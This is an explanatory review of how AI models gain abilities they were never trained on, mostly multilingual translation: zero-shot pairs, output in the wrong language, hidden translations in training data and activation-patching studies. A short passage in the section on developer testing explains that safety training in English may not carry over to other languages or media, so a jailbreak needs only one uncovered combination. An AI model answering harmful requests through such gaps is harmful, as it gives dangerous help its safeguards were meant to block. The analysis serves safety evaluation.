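# Untrained abilities from shared representations in AI models: how they arise, how far they can be predicted, and how to test for them

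## What counts as an ability that nobody trained?

Large AI models can do some things that their training contained no examples of. A model that has learned to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish can often translate Portuguese directly into Spanish. A chatbot that learned from English examples to refuse dangerous requests may or may not refuse them in French. Researchers call the effect of training in one language, task or medium on behaviour in another transfer, and they call transfer that makes performance worse interference. The usual explanation for transfer is that a model represents inputs with the same meaning in much the same way, whatever their language or medium, so what it learns to do with that representation works for all of them. There is good evidence for this, but an ability that looks untrained can have other sources.

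### From text to numbers and back

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called parameters, start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time to make the right output more probable. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) describes a translation model built at Facebook that uses one list of 128,000 tokens for 100 languages. The model turns each token into a vector, here a row of 1,024 numbers, and passes the vectors through 12 layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector using the other tokens in the sentence, so the vector for "bank" is different near "river" than near "loan". A small sub-network then processes each vector separately. A second stack of 12 layers writes the translation token by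 token. At each step it computes how probable every token in the list is, given the source sentence, the translation so far and a marker for the target language. A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for an input or a concept partway through this calculation.

No part of this basic design is specific to French. The same parameters process every language, partly to reduce the number of models needed. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) points out that 100 languages would require about 100² models if each translation direction had its own. Training also favors reuse, because an adjustment that helps with negation in both French and Spanish lowers the total error more than one that helps with French alone. Still, shared parameters do not guarantee shared representations. A network could process French and Korean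 through the same layers but keep them in separate regions of its number space, so that little of what it learned about one helped with the other. A representation is shared when it is nearly the same for inputs with the same meaning in different languages, tasks or media, and the same later computation uses it.

Chatbots go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text (780 billion tokens for PaLM, a Google model from 2022), and picks up grammar, facts and a wide range of skills. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions with good answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which about 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model conversational behavior. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and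 behave acceptably. Because people choose its examples, safety training covers much less than pretraining, which includes a large part of what people have put on the web, in many languages.

### One hundred languages

Suppose a developer wants one model to translate between any two of 100 languages, which makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 directions. Translations to or from English are the easiest to find, so the developer trains only on those, with 99 directions into English and 99 out of it. The other 9,702 directions, 98% of the total, have no training examples. Each is an untrained pairing, a combination of two elements (here a source and a target language) that was absent from training although each element was present. For example, the model has been trained to translate Icelandic into English and English into Zulu, but not Icelandic into Zulu.

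Training on Icelandic-to-English translation teaches the first stack to turn Icelandic sentences into vectors from which the second stack can write English. Training on English-to-Zulu translation teaches the second stack to write Zulu from the vectors for English sentences. The model can then translate Icelandic to Zulu if the vectors for an Icelandic sentence are close enough to those for its English equivalent that the second stack can write Zulu from them, though nothing in the training examples requires them to be that close.

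Fan and colleagues trained a model of this kind, using only translations into or out of English, and measured it in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. It averaged 31.0 into English and 24.2 out of English. On about 2,500 directions that did not involve English, it averaged 5.7, close to useless. When they made the same model translate in two steps, through English, the average rose to 10.4. The model could therefore translate both into and out of English, but it combined these skills poorly when it had to translate in one step.

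The same design trained on direct examples for 2,200 directions reached 15.9. Surprisingly, the added training also improved non-English directions for which this model had no direct examples. Fan and colleagues measured 18.5 on these, against 7.6 for the English-only model.

### New sentences, new combinations, new languages

A task can be new to a model in several ways that are easy to confuse. *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) separates them for systems that answer questions from a database. The elements of a question are the relations, classes and functions it involves. *T* is the set of elements in the training questions, and *Q* is the set in a test question.

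- If *Q* lies wholly within *T*, and the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, the input is new but of a familiar kind.
- If *Q* lies wholly within *T* but training never put those elements together in this way, the combination is new.
- If some member of *Q* is missing from *T*, the system faces an element it has never seen.

For the translation model, these would be translating a new Icelandic sentence into English, translating an Icelandic sentence into Zulu, and translating a sentence from a language absent from its training. Abilities that arise from shared representations belong with the second case, Icelandic to Zulu. Johnson and colleagues likewise report that Google's system could handle new pairs only among languages it had seen individually in training, "not for entirely new ones". The term "zero-shot" can cause confusion here because Gu and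 colleagues use it only for unseen elements, while in translation research it means that training included no example of the pairing or task, so it also covers new combinations.

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) states the distinction as a condition on the data. Every component in the test must have occurred in training. If one did not, the problem is "not compositional" and requires interpolation or extrapolation instead. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a toy example that meets this condition. A model trains on the commands "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", and then has to carry out "jump twice and turn left".

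Toy commands are built from a written list of elements, but no such list exists for web text. For example, a polite refusal, in Zulu, of a request about explosives could be counted as a combination of two elements or of four. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, describes this kind of generalisation as "not easy to pin down empirically". For models trained on web text, the first difficulty is that we don't know what is in *T*.

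### Untrained, unplanned, undetected

An ability is untrained if the training data held no examples of it, unplanned if the developer did not intend it, and undetected if nobody has run a test that could reveal it. News coverage tends to treat these as the same. The 9,702 directions above are untrained, but a developer who builds such a model may well hope for them and will probably test some.

Computer security is an example of an unplanned ability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to the article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on such tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.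 The skill is still not untrained in the strict sense, because the model has very likely seen many examples of security flaws in public code and public writing about code.

PaLM's translation shows how a standard test can understate an ability that a model already has. Researchers usually named the target language in English when they asked PaLM to translate. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) used the language's own name instead ("Français" for "French"), and the average quality of translation out of English rose by 14 points on chrF, which scores overlapping characters from 0 to 100. Much of the gain came from PaLM answering in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. With five worked examples in the prompt, the difference between the two ways of naming the language vanished.

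Sometimes no test exists. Anthropic first included an assessment of the accuracy gap between English and low-resource languages in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, in February 2026. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Low-resource languages have little digital text and few tools, and so little training data.

### Three rival explanations

When a model does something its developer never set out to teach, one explanation is recombination, in which the model learned the elements separately and shared representations let it combine them, as in the Icelandic-to-Zulu example. If so, the model should keep most of the ability even when every direct example of the pairing is removed from its training data, and anything that makes the two languages' representations less similar should weaken it.

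An ability may also seem untrained because nobody noticed the relevant examples in the training data. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found that supposedly English text collections contained hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens, though these made up less than 1% of the text. Models did better in languages they had seen more of. Briakou and colleagues found over 30 million translated sentence pairs in PaLM's training data, linking English with 44 other languages. Only 0.34% of the training texts contained such a pair, but each language had thousands, so PaLM's translation between English and these languages was not zero-shot.

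They also trained small models with and without the texts that contained translations. At 1 billion parameters, removing those texts cut the average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1. At 8 billion, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to depend less on hidden examples, though the comparison covers only two sizes and no filter catches every translation.

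The clearest comparison of recombination with hidden examples is in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Shao, Tang and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on web text in English plus French, German or Spanish, once with all the documents and once without those their filter had marked as bilingual, about 2% of the total. Removing the bilingual documents lowered average translation quality from 22.3 BLEU to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those that merely mixed languages raised it to 12.4. The models' ability to translate therefore came mostly from hidden examples.

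Other abilities persisted without the bilingual documents. On one test with the question in one language and the passage in another, accuracy went from 21.7% to 23.2%. On a second, which also required the answer in the other language, it fell from 30.4% to 27.5%. Sentences with the same meaning still had matching representations inside the models, though the match between individual words had weakened considerably. These results look like recombination. Shao and colleagues also report stable scores on reasoning tests within each language, but these are weaker evidence, since a model can learn to pass a French test from French text. On some of these tests, their models also scored little better than guessing. The models were small (1.35 billion parameters), and all four languages use the Latin alphabet.

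The remaining explanation is elicitation, meaning that pretraining had already produced the ability and fine-tuning only brought it out. OpenAI's InstructGPT might be an example, since it followed instructions in languages that barely appeared in its fine-tuning data. More generally, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists the evidence for this: a few examples, a change to a few parameters or a well-written prompt can be enough to get a pretrained model to perform a complex task. It also makes the fair criticism that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" and "capabilities".

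Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that performance in mathematics, coding and other skills kept improving as they added fine-tuning examples, following a power law. Hirata, Hong and Kailkhura (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of fine-tuning is superficial by isolating the part that only alters the final choice of tokens. That part accounted for a significant share of the effect, particularly in safety tasks, but not all of it.

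Elicitation can be true alongside either of the other two explanations. It places the origin of an ability in pretraining, which could have produced the ability by recombination or from examples that nobody had noticed. Telling these apart requires access to the training data, and preferably the means to retrain the model without part of it. Outsiders rarely have either for commercial models.

### What developers test and what users try

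An untrained language pair that fails leaves a gap in a translation company's product, but the awkward case for safety is an ability that transfers without its safeguard. A model may have the language skills and knowledge to answer a request for dangerous instructions in a language that its safety training left out, but not refuse it as it would in English. Measurements by Hirata and colleagues suggest that much of safety training is a shallow adjustment to the choice of words. If so, it is not obvious why an adjustment learned on English words should carry over to other languages.

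Developers mostly test the abilities they trained, because those are the ones they have examples and graders for, but users can try anything. With 100 languages, ten kinds of harmful request and three media (text, images and speech), there are 3,000 combinations, and safety training in English text covers ten of them. Someone looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, needs only one combination that works.

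Results can be uneven even within the tested part, as the tests of Claude Mythos Preview illustrate. *Section 8*, an online summary of the model's system card, reports that it responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences across the seven languages tested. But it failed more than a quarter of the time in one category, illegal and controlled substances, which Anthropic had only just added to the tests.

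## How did translation systems learn pairs of languages they were never taught?

Nobody can list every combination of language and task in the web text used to train a modern chatbot, so it is hard to know which ones are untrained. Translation systems of the 2010s learned only from pairs of sentences with a known source and target language, so a developer could leave out one direction and test whether the system could still translate it. Johnson and colleagues at Google did this in 2016 with Portuguese and Spanish. The system could translate the untrained direction, though less well than by going through English. Later work has shown a good deal about why untrained directions do worse, and much of the explanation has little to do with meaning.

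### One network and a marker

Most earlier multilingual systems used a separate encoder for each source language, to turn sentences into vectors, and a separate decoder for each target language, to turn those vectors into a translation. One such system could translate a language pair it hadn't been trained on only after its developers fine-tuned it on sentence pairs that the system itself had generated.

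Johnson and colleagues used a single encoder and a single decoder for all languages. They kept Google's existing design for one language pair, with its 255 million parameters, and changed only the data:

1. They cut the text of all the languages into word pieces from one list of about 32,000.
2. They put an extra token in front of every source sentence to name the target language. Nothing named the source language, which the network had to work out from the words.
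3. They mixed the examples from all directions at random, usually repeating those from smaller collections so that every direction counted equally.

Suppose this network trains only on Portuguese-to-English and English-to-Spanish examples, and then receives a Portuguese sentence behind the Spanish marker. The encoder has often processed both Portuguese sentences and the Spanish marker, but never together. The decoder has produced plenty of Spanish, but only from encodings of English. As with Icelandic and Zulu, the translation can work if the encoder gives the Portuguese sentence roughly the same vectors as its English equivalent. Separate encoders for Portuguese and English could use unrelated vectors for the same meaning and still translate the training examples just as well. That is less likely with a single encoder, because its parameters have to serve both languages.

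In the training data, every Portuguese sentence was translated into English and every English sentence into Spanish, so the source language alone determined the target. A network could have ignored the target-language marker and still got every training example right. It would then have translated the Portuguese test sentences into English instead of Spanish.

### Portuguese into Spanish, Spanish into Japanese

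Johnson and colleagues compared five ways of translating Portuguese into Spanish with neural networks.

| System | Portuguese-Spanish examples in training | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | none | 21.62 |
| One network, trained on both directions of each pair | none | 24.75 |
| Two steps, through English | none | 30.91 |
| One network, trained on Portuguese to Spanish only | all available | 31.50 |
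| The four-direction network after a little further training on direct examples | about a tenth as many | 31.77 |

The researchers had expected zero-shot translation not to work at all, so a score of 21.62 surprised them. It was still a poor method. Translating through English scored nine points higher, and even an older system built on phrase tables reached 28.99 that way. Translating directly did have a practical advantage, since going through English takes twice as long and can lose meaning at both steps.

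The gain of about three points from the four-direction network looks odd, because the added directions (Spanish to English and English to Portuguese) are the reverse of what the task needs. Johnson and colleagues took the gain as a sign that the network had learned a common representation of all three languages. The shortcut suggests another possible reason, which is that the network could no longer ignore the marker once English sentences could be translated into either Spanish or Portuguese.

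The last row of the table may matter most in practice. A network that had never seen a direct example needed only a small number of them to match one trained on the full set. The same happened with Ukrainian and Russian. A network trained only on pairs with English scored 16.73 from Ukrainian into Russian. Further training on direct examples, about 3% as long as the original training, raised the score to 29.92. A new network trained with direct data from the start scored only slightly higher, at 30.53.

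Portuguese and Spanish are closely related, but the ability also appeared between unrelated languages. Johnson and colleagues tested Spanish into Japanese with a larger system trained on 12 directions, all to or from English. It scored 9.14 BLEU when translating directly, about half the 18.00 it scored when translating through English.

### Sentences that cluster by meaning, and some that don't

If the shared-representation explanation is right, sentences with the same meaning should produce similar vectors whatever their language. Johnson and colleagues looked for this in a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They took 74 sentences available in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two, which gave 444 translations. At each step of a translation, the decoder receives a weighted sum of the encoder's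 vectors. The researchers collected all 9,978 of these sums and projected them into three dimensions with a method that tries to keep nearby points close together.

The points formed clusters, each generally containing translations of one sentence across a mix of source and target languages. The clusters also included translations from Japanese to Korean and from Korean to Japanese, the two directions without training examples.

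The network that scored 21.62 showed a different pattern. When the team plotted 153 sentences from it in the same way, a large region away from both trained directions held mostly Portuguese-to-Spanish translations, though others fell near the trained directions. The translations in the separate region tended to score worse. Across all the Portuguese-to-Spanish translations, quality fell as the distance from the vectors of a trained direction grew, with a correlation of -0.42. The explanation predicts a negative correlation, but this one is modest, accounting for about 18% of the variation in quality. The team called for a more reliable measure, which might predict the quality of a zero-shot translation while the system was still writing it.

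In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) showed more directly that translation between untrained pairs depends on shared representations. Their system at Amazon gave each language its own encoder and decoder, with one shared layer between them. They trained it only on pairs that included English, and at first it failed on untrained pairs, scoring below 1 BLEU from French into Russian. They concluded that the system had learned two separate tasks. The English decoder received only encodings of other languages, while the other decoders received only encodings of English. Because no decoder had to work from both, training did not push the system to encode English and French similarly.

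The researchers then added a trivial task, copying sentences within each language. The Russian decoder now had to write Russian from encodings of both Russian and English, so the two kinds of encoding had to be compatible. This change raised the score for French into Russian from almost nothing to 18.24. The table gives some of the scores on United Nations documents. The figures for the other three systems come from earlier work.

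| Direction | Single shared network, zero-shot | Lu and colleagues, zero-shot | Two steps, through English | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to Russian | 8.77 | 18.24 | 20.87 | 28.29 |
| Spanish to Chinese | 8.62 | 17.66 | 26.03 | 32.36 |
| Spanish to French | 15.04 | 30.08 | 31.84 | 41.38 |

Here, the single shared network designed by Johnson and colleagues did about half as well as the Amazon system. Zero-shot translation between related languages came within two points of bridging (translating through a third language), but training directly on the language pair did far better than either.

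Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using the shared layer's vectors for 5,000 English restaurant and shop reviews as input. It then classified French reviews with 91.1% accuracy and German ones with 89.2%, about as well as a classifier that worked on English translations of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 88.5% of the French reviews and 86.7% of the German ones were positive, so a program that always guessed "positive" would have done nearly as well.

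### Translations in the wrong language

Zero-shot translations often score badly because they are in the wrong language. A system asked to translate French into German, for example, may produce English or repeat the French. Researchers call this the off-target problem. They measure it by running a language detector on the output and calculating the share of translations that are not in the requested language.

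The share of translations that come out in the wrong language can be very high. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, trained systems on English paired with five other languages. Depending on the data and design, 21% to 40% of translations on the 20 untrained directions were in the wrong language, against less than 2% on trained directions. With 100 languages, the wrong-language share on untrained directions was 92.7%, and average quality was 1.2 BLEU. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, found that an average of 29% of translations were in the wrong language across 90 untrained directions among ten languages. From Turkish into Gujarati, the share was 95%. Of the wrong-language translations in their system, 77% were in English and 15% copied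 the source.

Most errors are in English, which fits the shortcut described above. In data built around English, every sentence from another language is translated into English, so a system that has learned to always turn French into English will be right until it is asked to translate French into another language, such as German. Researchers have also found several more specific causes.

Errors in the training data can teach a translation system that copying the source sentence is sometimes correct. Wang and colleagues ran a language detector over a popular collection of sentence pairs and found that the "translation" was in the source language in 5.8% of examples, and in about 9% for French, German and Romanian. In trained directions, the many good examples outweigh the bad ones, but an untrained direction has no good examples to counter what the system learned about copying.

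*Shared word pieces.* The common vocabulary that helps languages share also makes it harder to keep them apart. Chen and colleagues counted how often each token appears in each language and measured the difference between two languages *A* and *B* as

D(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log [A(x) / B(x)],

where A(x) is the share of token x in language *A*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The measure is zero when two languages use the same tokens equally often, and it grows as they diverge. Across directions, the off-target rate had an average correlation of -0.77 with the difference between target and source, so translation between languages with similar vocabularies went wrong more often. Similarity between languages therefore seems to work both ways. It helped Johnson and colleagues get from Portuguese to Spanish, and it also makes it easier to slip from one language into another.

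Chen and colleagues then gave each language its own tokens in the decoder. The off-target rate fell from 29% to 5%, but the network grew from 308 to 515 million parameters. When they separated the tokens in the encoder too, the rate rose to 84%. They think that without any shared tokens, the system learned which input language goes with which output language and did not use the marker. They eventually split only the tokens that languages share most, which brought the rate down to 8% and improved BLEU by 1.9 without requiring more computation for training.

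Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LCS*, compared positions for the marker that names the target language in systems trained on 100 languages. With the marker in front of the source sentence, 44% of zero-shot translations were in the right language, 39% were in the source language and 4% were in English. With the target marker at the start of the translation and a source marker in front of the source sentence, only 14% were in the right language and 72% were in English. Removing the faulty examples from the training data raised the share in the right language to 82% with the first arrangement and 29% with the second.

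Fan and colleagues' Facebook model marks the target language at the start of the translation. This may partly explain the very low score of its English-only version between other languages, 5.7 BLEU, because some translations may have been in the wrong language. Data and training differ too much to say how many.

Sun and colleagues also found that the encoder's vectors for sentences with the same meaning in different languages grow more similar from the first layer to the fifth, then less similar in the sixth, which is the last. The network seems to form a common representation and then adapt it to a particular language. So they specified the target language only in the last two layers. Even with the faulty training data, 85% of translations were then in the right language.

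During training, a decoder predicts each word from preceding words that are always correct, but in use it relies on the words it has already produced, which may be wrong. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (Zan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens inside the decoder in both situations. When the preceding words were in the right language, the vectors for different target languages stayed separate, even on untrained directions. When the preceding words were in the wrong language, the vectors stayed separate on trained directions but mixed together on untrained ones. An English word early in a sentence can therefore cause the rest to come out in English too.

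Johnson and colleagues saw signs of this in 2016. When they blended the Japanese and Korean markers in varying proportions, the output usually switched from one language to the other when the blend was about half and half, and sometimes it switched in the middle of a sentence. They suggested that the further the decoder gets from the marker, the more the words already written determine the language. Sun and colleagues later measured such a drift when the marker was at the start of the translation. Over the course of a sentence, the share of words in the right language fell by about 20 percentage points, and the share in English rose by about as much.

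For their repair, Zan and colleagues took existing translation examples, replaced the target-language marker in each with the marker for another language chosen at random, and trained the system to make these mismatched translations less probable. On one benchmark, this improved zero-shot quality by 9.1 BLEU with 0.3% more training.

### What the repairs reveal

One repair requires no training. Wang and colleagues listed the tokens that occur in each target language and set the probability of every other token to zero during translation. In the 100-language system, this alone reduced off-target translations from 92.7% to 23.1% and raised BLEU on untrained directions from 1.2 to 9.4. Since the parameters had not changed, much of the ability was already there, hidden by the system's tendency to output English. Anyone who had tested the system in the ordinary way would have wrongly concluded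 that it could not translate between these languages.

That preference was so strong that, when translating French into German, the six-language system gave about 39% of its probability to tokens from outside German. Letting the system consider more candidate translations before choosing one made its translations worse in untrained directions, because the extra candidates were often fluent sentences in the wrong language that it rated as highly probable.

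Translating into the wrong language was only part of the problem. With both cleaned data and restricted tokens, the 100-language system scored 10.0 BLEU on untrained directions, and 16.4% of those translations were still in the wrong language. It scored 27.0 on trained directions. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the trained directions all involve English, but a 17-point gap is too large to be explained by the remaining wrong-language translations.

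Another common fix is to have the system generate its own examples for the missing directions and train on them. This works well, but it requires much more training and can lower quality on the original directions. It also means the missing directions are no longer untrained.

### Was PaLM's translation untrained?

By the early 2020s, general language models could translate, although they weren't built as translation systems. Briakou and colleagues found 30 million translated sentence pairs in the training data of one such model, PaLM. PaLM therefore had translation examples to learn from, and its ability to translate was not a more impressive version of the 2016 result, as it had seemed.

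These translations were good. An ordinary French-to-English system trained on 3.3 million of the pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset. They also covered many languages. The amount of ordinary text in a language predicted the number of texts with translations almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.938), so any model trained on enough web text in a language has probably seen translations of it. Researchers typically asked language models to translate by writing the name of a language and a colon before each sentence, and this was one of the most frequent formats among the translations in PaLM's data. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives such accidental exposure as the source of language models' ability to translate before any fine-tuning.

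It is less clear how much the ability depends on these examples. Removing them lowered the smaller test model's score into English by 7.4 BLEU, but the larger one's by only 1.8. Briakou and colleagues also trained the larger model with all detectable non-English text removed. It still scored 17.3 from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, compared with 24.0 for the model trained on all the text. The detection tools surely missed some foreign text, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer's finding about supposedly English collections suggests, and the ability appeared only for languages in the Latin script, where a model can translate partly by recognising similar words. Removing the non-English text hurt translation out of English far more. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average chrF score for the four languages fell from 47.7 to 25.8.

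So hidden examples explain much of how small models translate between English and other major languages, and some of how larger ones do. It is still unclear how PaLM translated between two languages other than English, because Briakou and colleagues counted only translation pairs that included English. Web text surely contains French and Korean side by side somewhere, but nobody has counted how often. If it had seen only pairs with English, PaLM translating French into Korean would be much like Google's system translating Portuguese into Spanish.

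A language model may use both sources even when translating single words. *Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025) looked inside the open model OLMo as it translated English words into Chinese. For "biology", OLMo relied on the English and Chinese words having appeared together in the training text. For "bronchitis", the most probable token inside the model was the one for "lung", which suggests that OLMo translated the word through a related idea.

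This objection mostly does not apply to the result of Johnson and colleagues. Their network was trained on sentence pairs, each filed under one translation direction, rather than on web documents with several languages side by side. No file paired Portuguese with Spanish. Sorting errors were possible, since Wang and colleagues found a rate of 5.8% in another collection, but those errors were mostly sentences left in the source language, which would teach a system to copy Portuguese rather than translate it into Spanish. Outsiders cannot check Google's data because it was internal.

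The experiment by Lu and colleagues addresses the objection more directly. If some French-Russian pairs had slipped into their training data and were the source of the ability, the system should have been able to translate French into Russian from the start. Instead, it scored below 1 until they added the copying task, which contains no translations but forces the encodings of different languages to be compatible. The ability appeared when the representations became shared, as the recombination explanation predicts.

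### Non-English pairs in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2016 to 2024 come from older systems that learned from sentence pairs built around English. Developers now usually start with a general language model and add translation data, which they find or generate for as many language pairs as they can. This has greatly improved translation between languages other than English, but it has also made it hard to tell which pairs are untrained.

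In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a family of Meta systems that covers more than 1,600 languages. They tested 514 translation directions without English, typically pairing a smaller language with a major one from the same region, such as Catalan with Spanish. Their main 8-billion-parameter system averaged 32.8 when translating from English and 30.0 when translating into the same languages from other major languages. These scores are on ChrF++, a version of chrF that also counts whole words. The loss without English is modest compared with the collapse of Fan and colleagues' English-only model in 2020, although the scales and tests differ. Some of the directions without English had their own training examples, so better recombination doesn't explain all of the improvement.

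The difficulty now lies in the target language. Alastruey and colleagues found that translation quality often depended on whether the target language was English, but depended little on whether the source was. Using translations of the Bible, they estimated that their 8-billion-parameter system could convey the main meaning of most sentences from about 440 languages into English. When translating from English, every earlier system they tried dropped to nearly random quality after 300 to 400 languages, and their own did so after about 1,200.

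Bridging is also still used, sometimes because users or developers arrange it. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) found that going through Italian improved translation from Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, by up to 2.15 points on ChrF++, and translation into it by up to 1.22. *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) describes a method that uses bridging to produce candidate translations and that beat strong alternatives on distant pairs such as Portuguese and Russian. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models that write out their reasoning may, without being asked, translate an Irish sentence into English first and then into Chinese.

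Something similar may happen out of sight. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested three families of open models on every pairing of 44 languages. For any two languages, they measured alignment, meaning how closely a model's vectors for sentences in one match those for the translations in the other. They then looked for the weights α and β with which the sum

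α · (source with English) + β · (English with target) + (1 − α − β) · (source with target)

best predicted translation quality. The third weight came out at or near zero. Once they knew how well each language was aligned with English, the alignment between the two languages themselves added almost nothing, even though neither was English in most pairings. For Qwen3, the best case, the prediction had a correlation of 0.91 with their measure of quality.

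In seven pairs of languages whose speakers can understand each other, the result was the opposite, with at least 84% of the weight on the direct alignment. These pairs cover only 14 translation directions, and a correlation cannot show which route a model takes. Still, the pattern makes sense and fits the 2016 results, in which Portuguese to Spanish worked far better than Spanish to Japanese.

The off-target problem persists where data is scarce. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) tested models on translation from English into low-resource languages. Scores were sometimes close to 1 out of 100 because the models did not reliably write in the right language or even the right script. Prompts that included worked examples and a translation into a related language helped steady the output, though not for Tunisian Arabic, where scores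 were already fairly high without them. Alastruey and colleagues report that all the systems they tested tend to produce the wrong language when the target language is rare.

Newer translation metrics can miss output in the wrong language. BLEU counts matching words, so an English sentence scores almost nothing against a German reference. Many newer metrics instead use a neural network to compare meanings, and some rely on representations that developers have deliberately made as similar as possible across languages. Such a metric can give a high score to a good translation in the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues therefore multiplied each score by a language detector's confidence that the output was in the right language. For their own metric, this raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.474 to 0.523. It did not solve the problem for closely related varieties. Human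 raters marked down translations that should have been in Egyptian Arabic but came out in Modern Standard Arabic, and none of the automatic metrics reflected this.

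## When do languages share representations inside a model?

Similar vectors are weak evidence that a model shares anything between languages. Google's 2016 translation system clustered sentences by meaning, but a network could do that and still process each language's vectors separately afterwards. Even models with no parameters in common can look alike inside. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, cite work in which models that had each learned a single language developed overlapping circuits for the same task. (A circuit is a set of parts of a network that together do one job.)

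A better test is to alter a representation while the model is running and see whether the output changes as it would if the languages shared that representation. These experiments show that large models share representations of simple words' meanings between languages. How much they share depends heavily on the training data, and a model whose representations match closely across languages can still fail to use in one language what it learned in another.

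### Swapping one word for another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts, copied a vector from the first run into the second at a chosen layer, and let the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied vector held information that the model uses.

The researchers mainly used Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words and then a word for the model to translate. In one case, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the first prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the second. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

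| Layer at which they copied the vector | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the copy |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying the last token's vector at layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the word. The vector therefore held the language by those layers and the word only in later ones. These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts.

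To change the word but keep the output language, the researchers copied vectors at an earlier position in the prompt, that of the word to be translated. They replaced the vectors for the French word for "lemon" with those for the German word for "book", from a given layer onward. When the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

Two hypotheses fit these results. The first is that the model represents concepts independently of language. Its representation of "book" would then be much the same whether the prompt was in German or French, and it would need one procedure per output language to put the concept into words. The second is that the vector represents a specifically German word, and the model has a separate procedure for translating from each language to each other language. With 100 languages, the second hypothesis would require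 9,900 procedures instead of 100.

The hypotheses differ in what should happen when the vectors for one word in several languages are averaged. Suppose the vector for a concept *C* in language *i* is the sum of a concept part, z(C), and a language part, z(i). The average over *k* languages is then

(1/k) Σ [z(C) + z(i)] = z(C) + (1/k) Σ z(i).

If a word's representation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging the representations of its translations keeps the concept part and averages only the language parts. If concept and language are entangled, the representation can't be split this way. The average would then match no word in any language, and a procedure for translating French words should do badly with it.

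Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for a word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. This made the correct Chinese word more probable than inserting a vector from a single language did, a result that only the first hypothesis predicts. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so it must have come from mixing languages. The researchers compare averaging across languages to a majority vote on what the word means.

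Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in other models, including one with 70 billion parameters and one trained specifically to be multilingual. Llama 2 could also define a word from its averaged vector about as well as when it read the word. But the experiments covered only simple concepts and no words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). They leave open whether concepts and languages are entangled in subtler ways.

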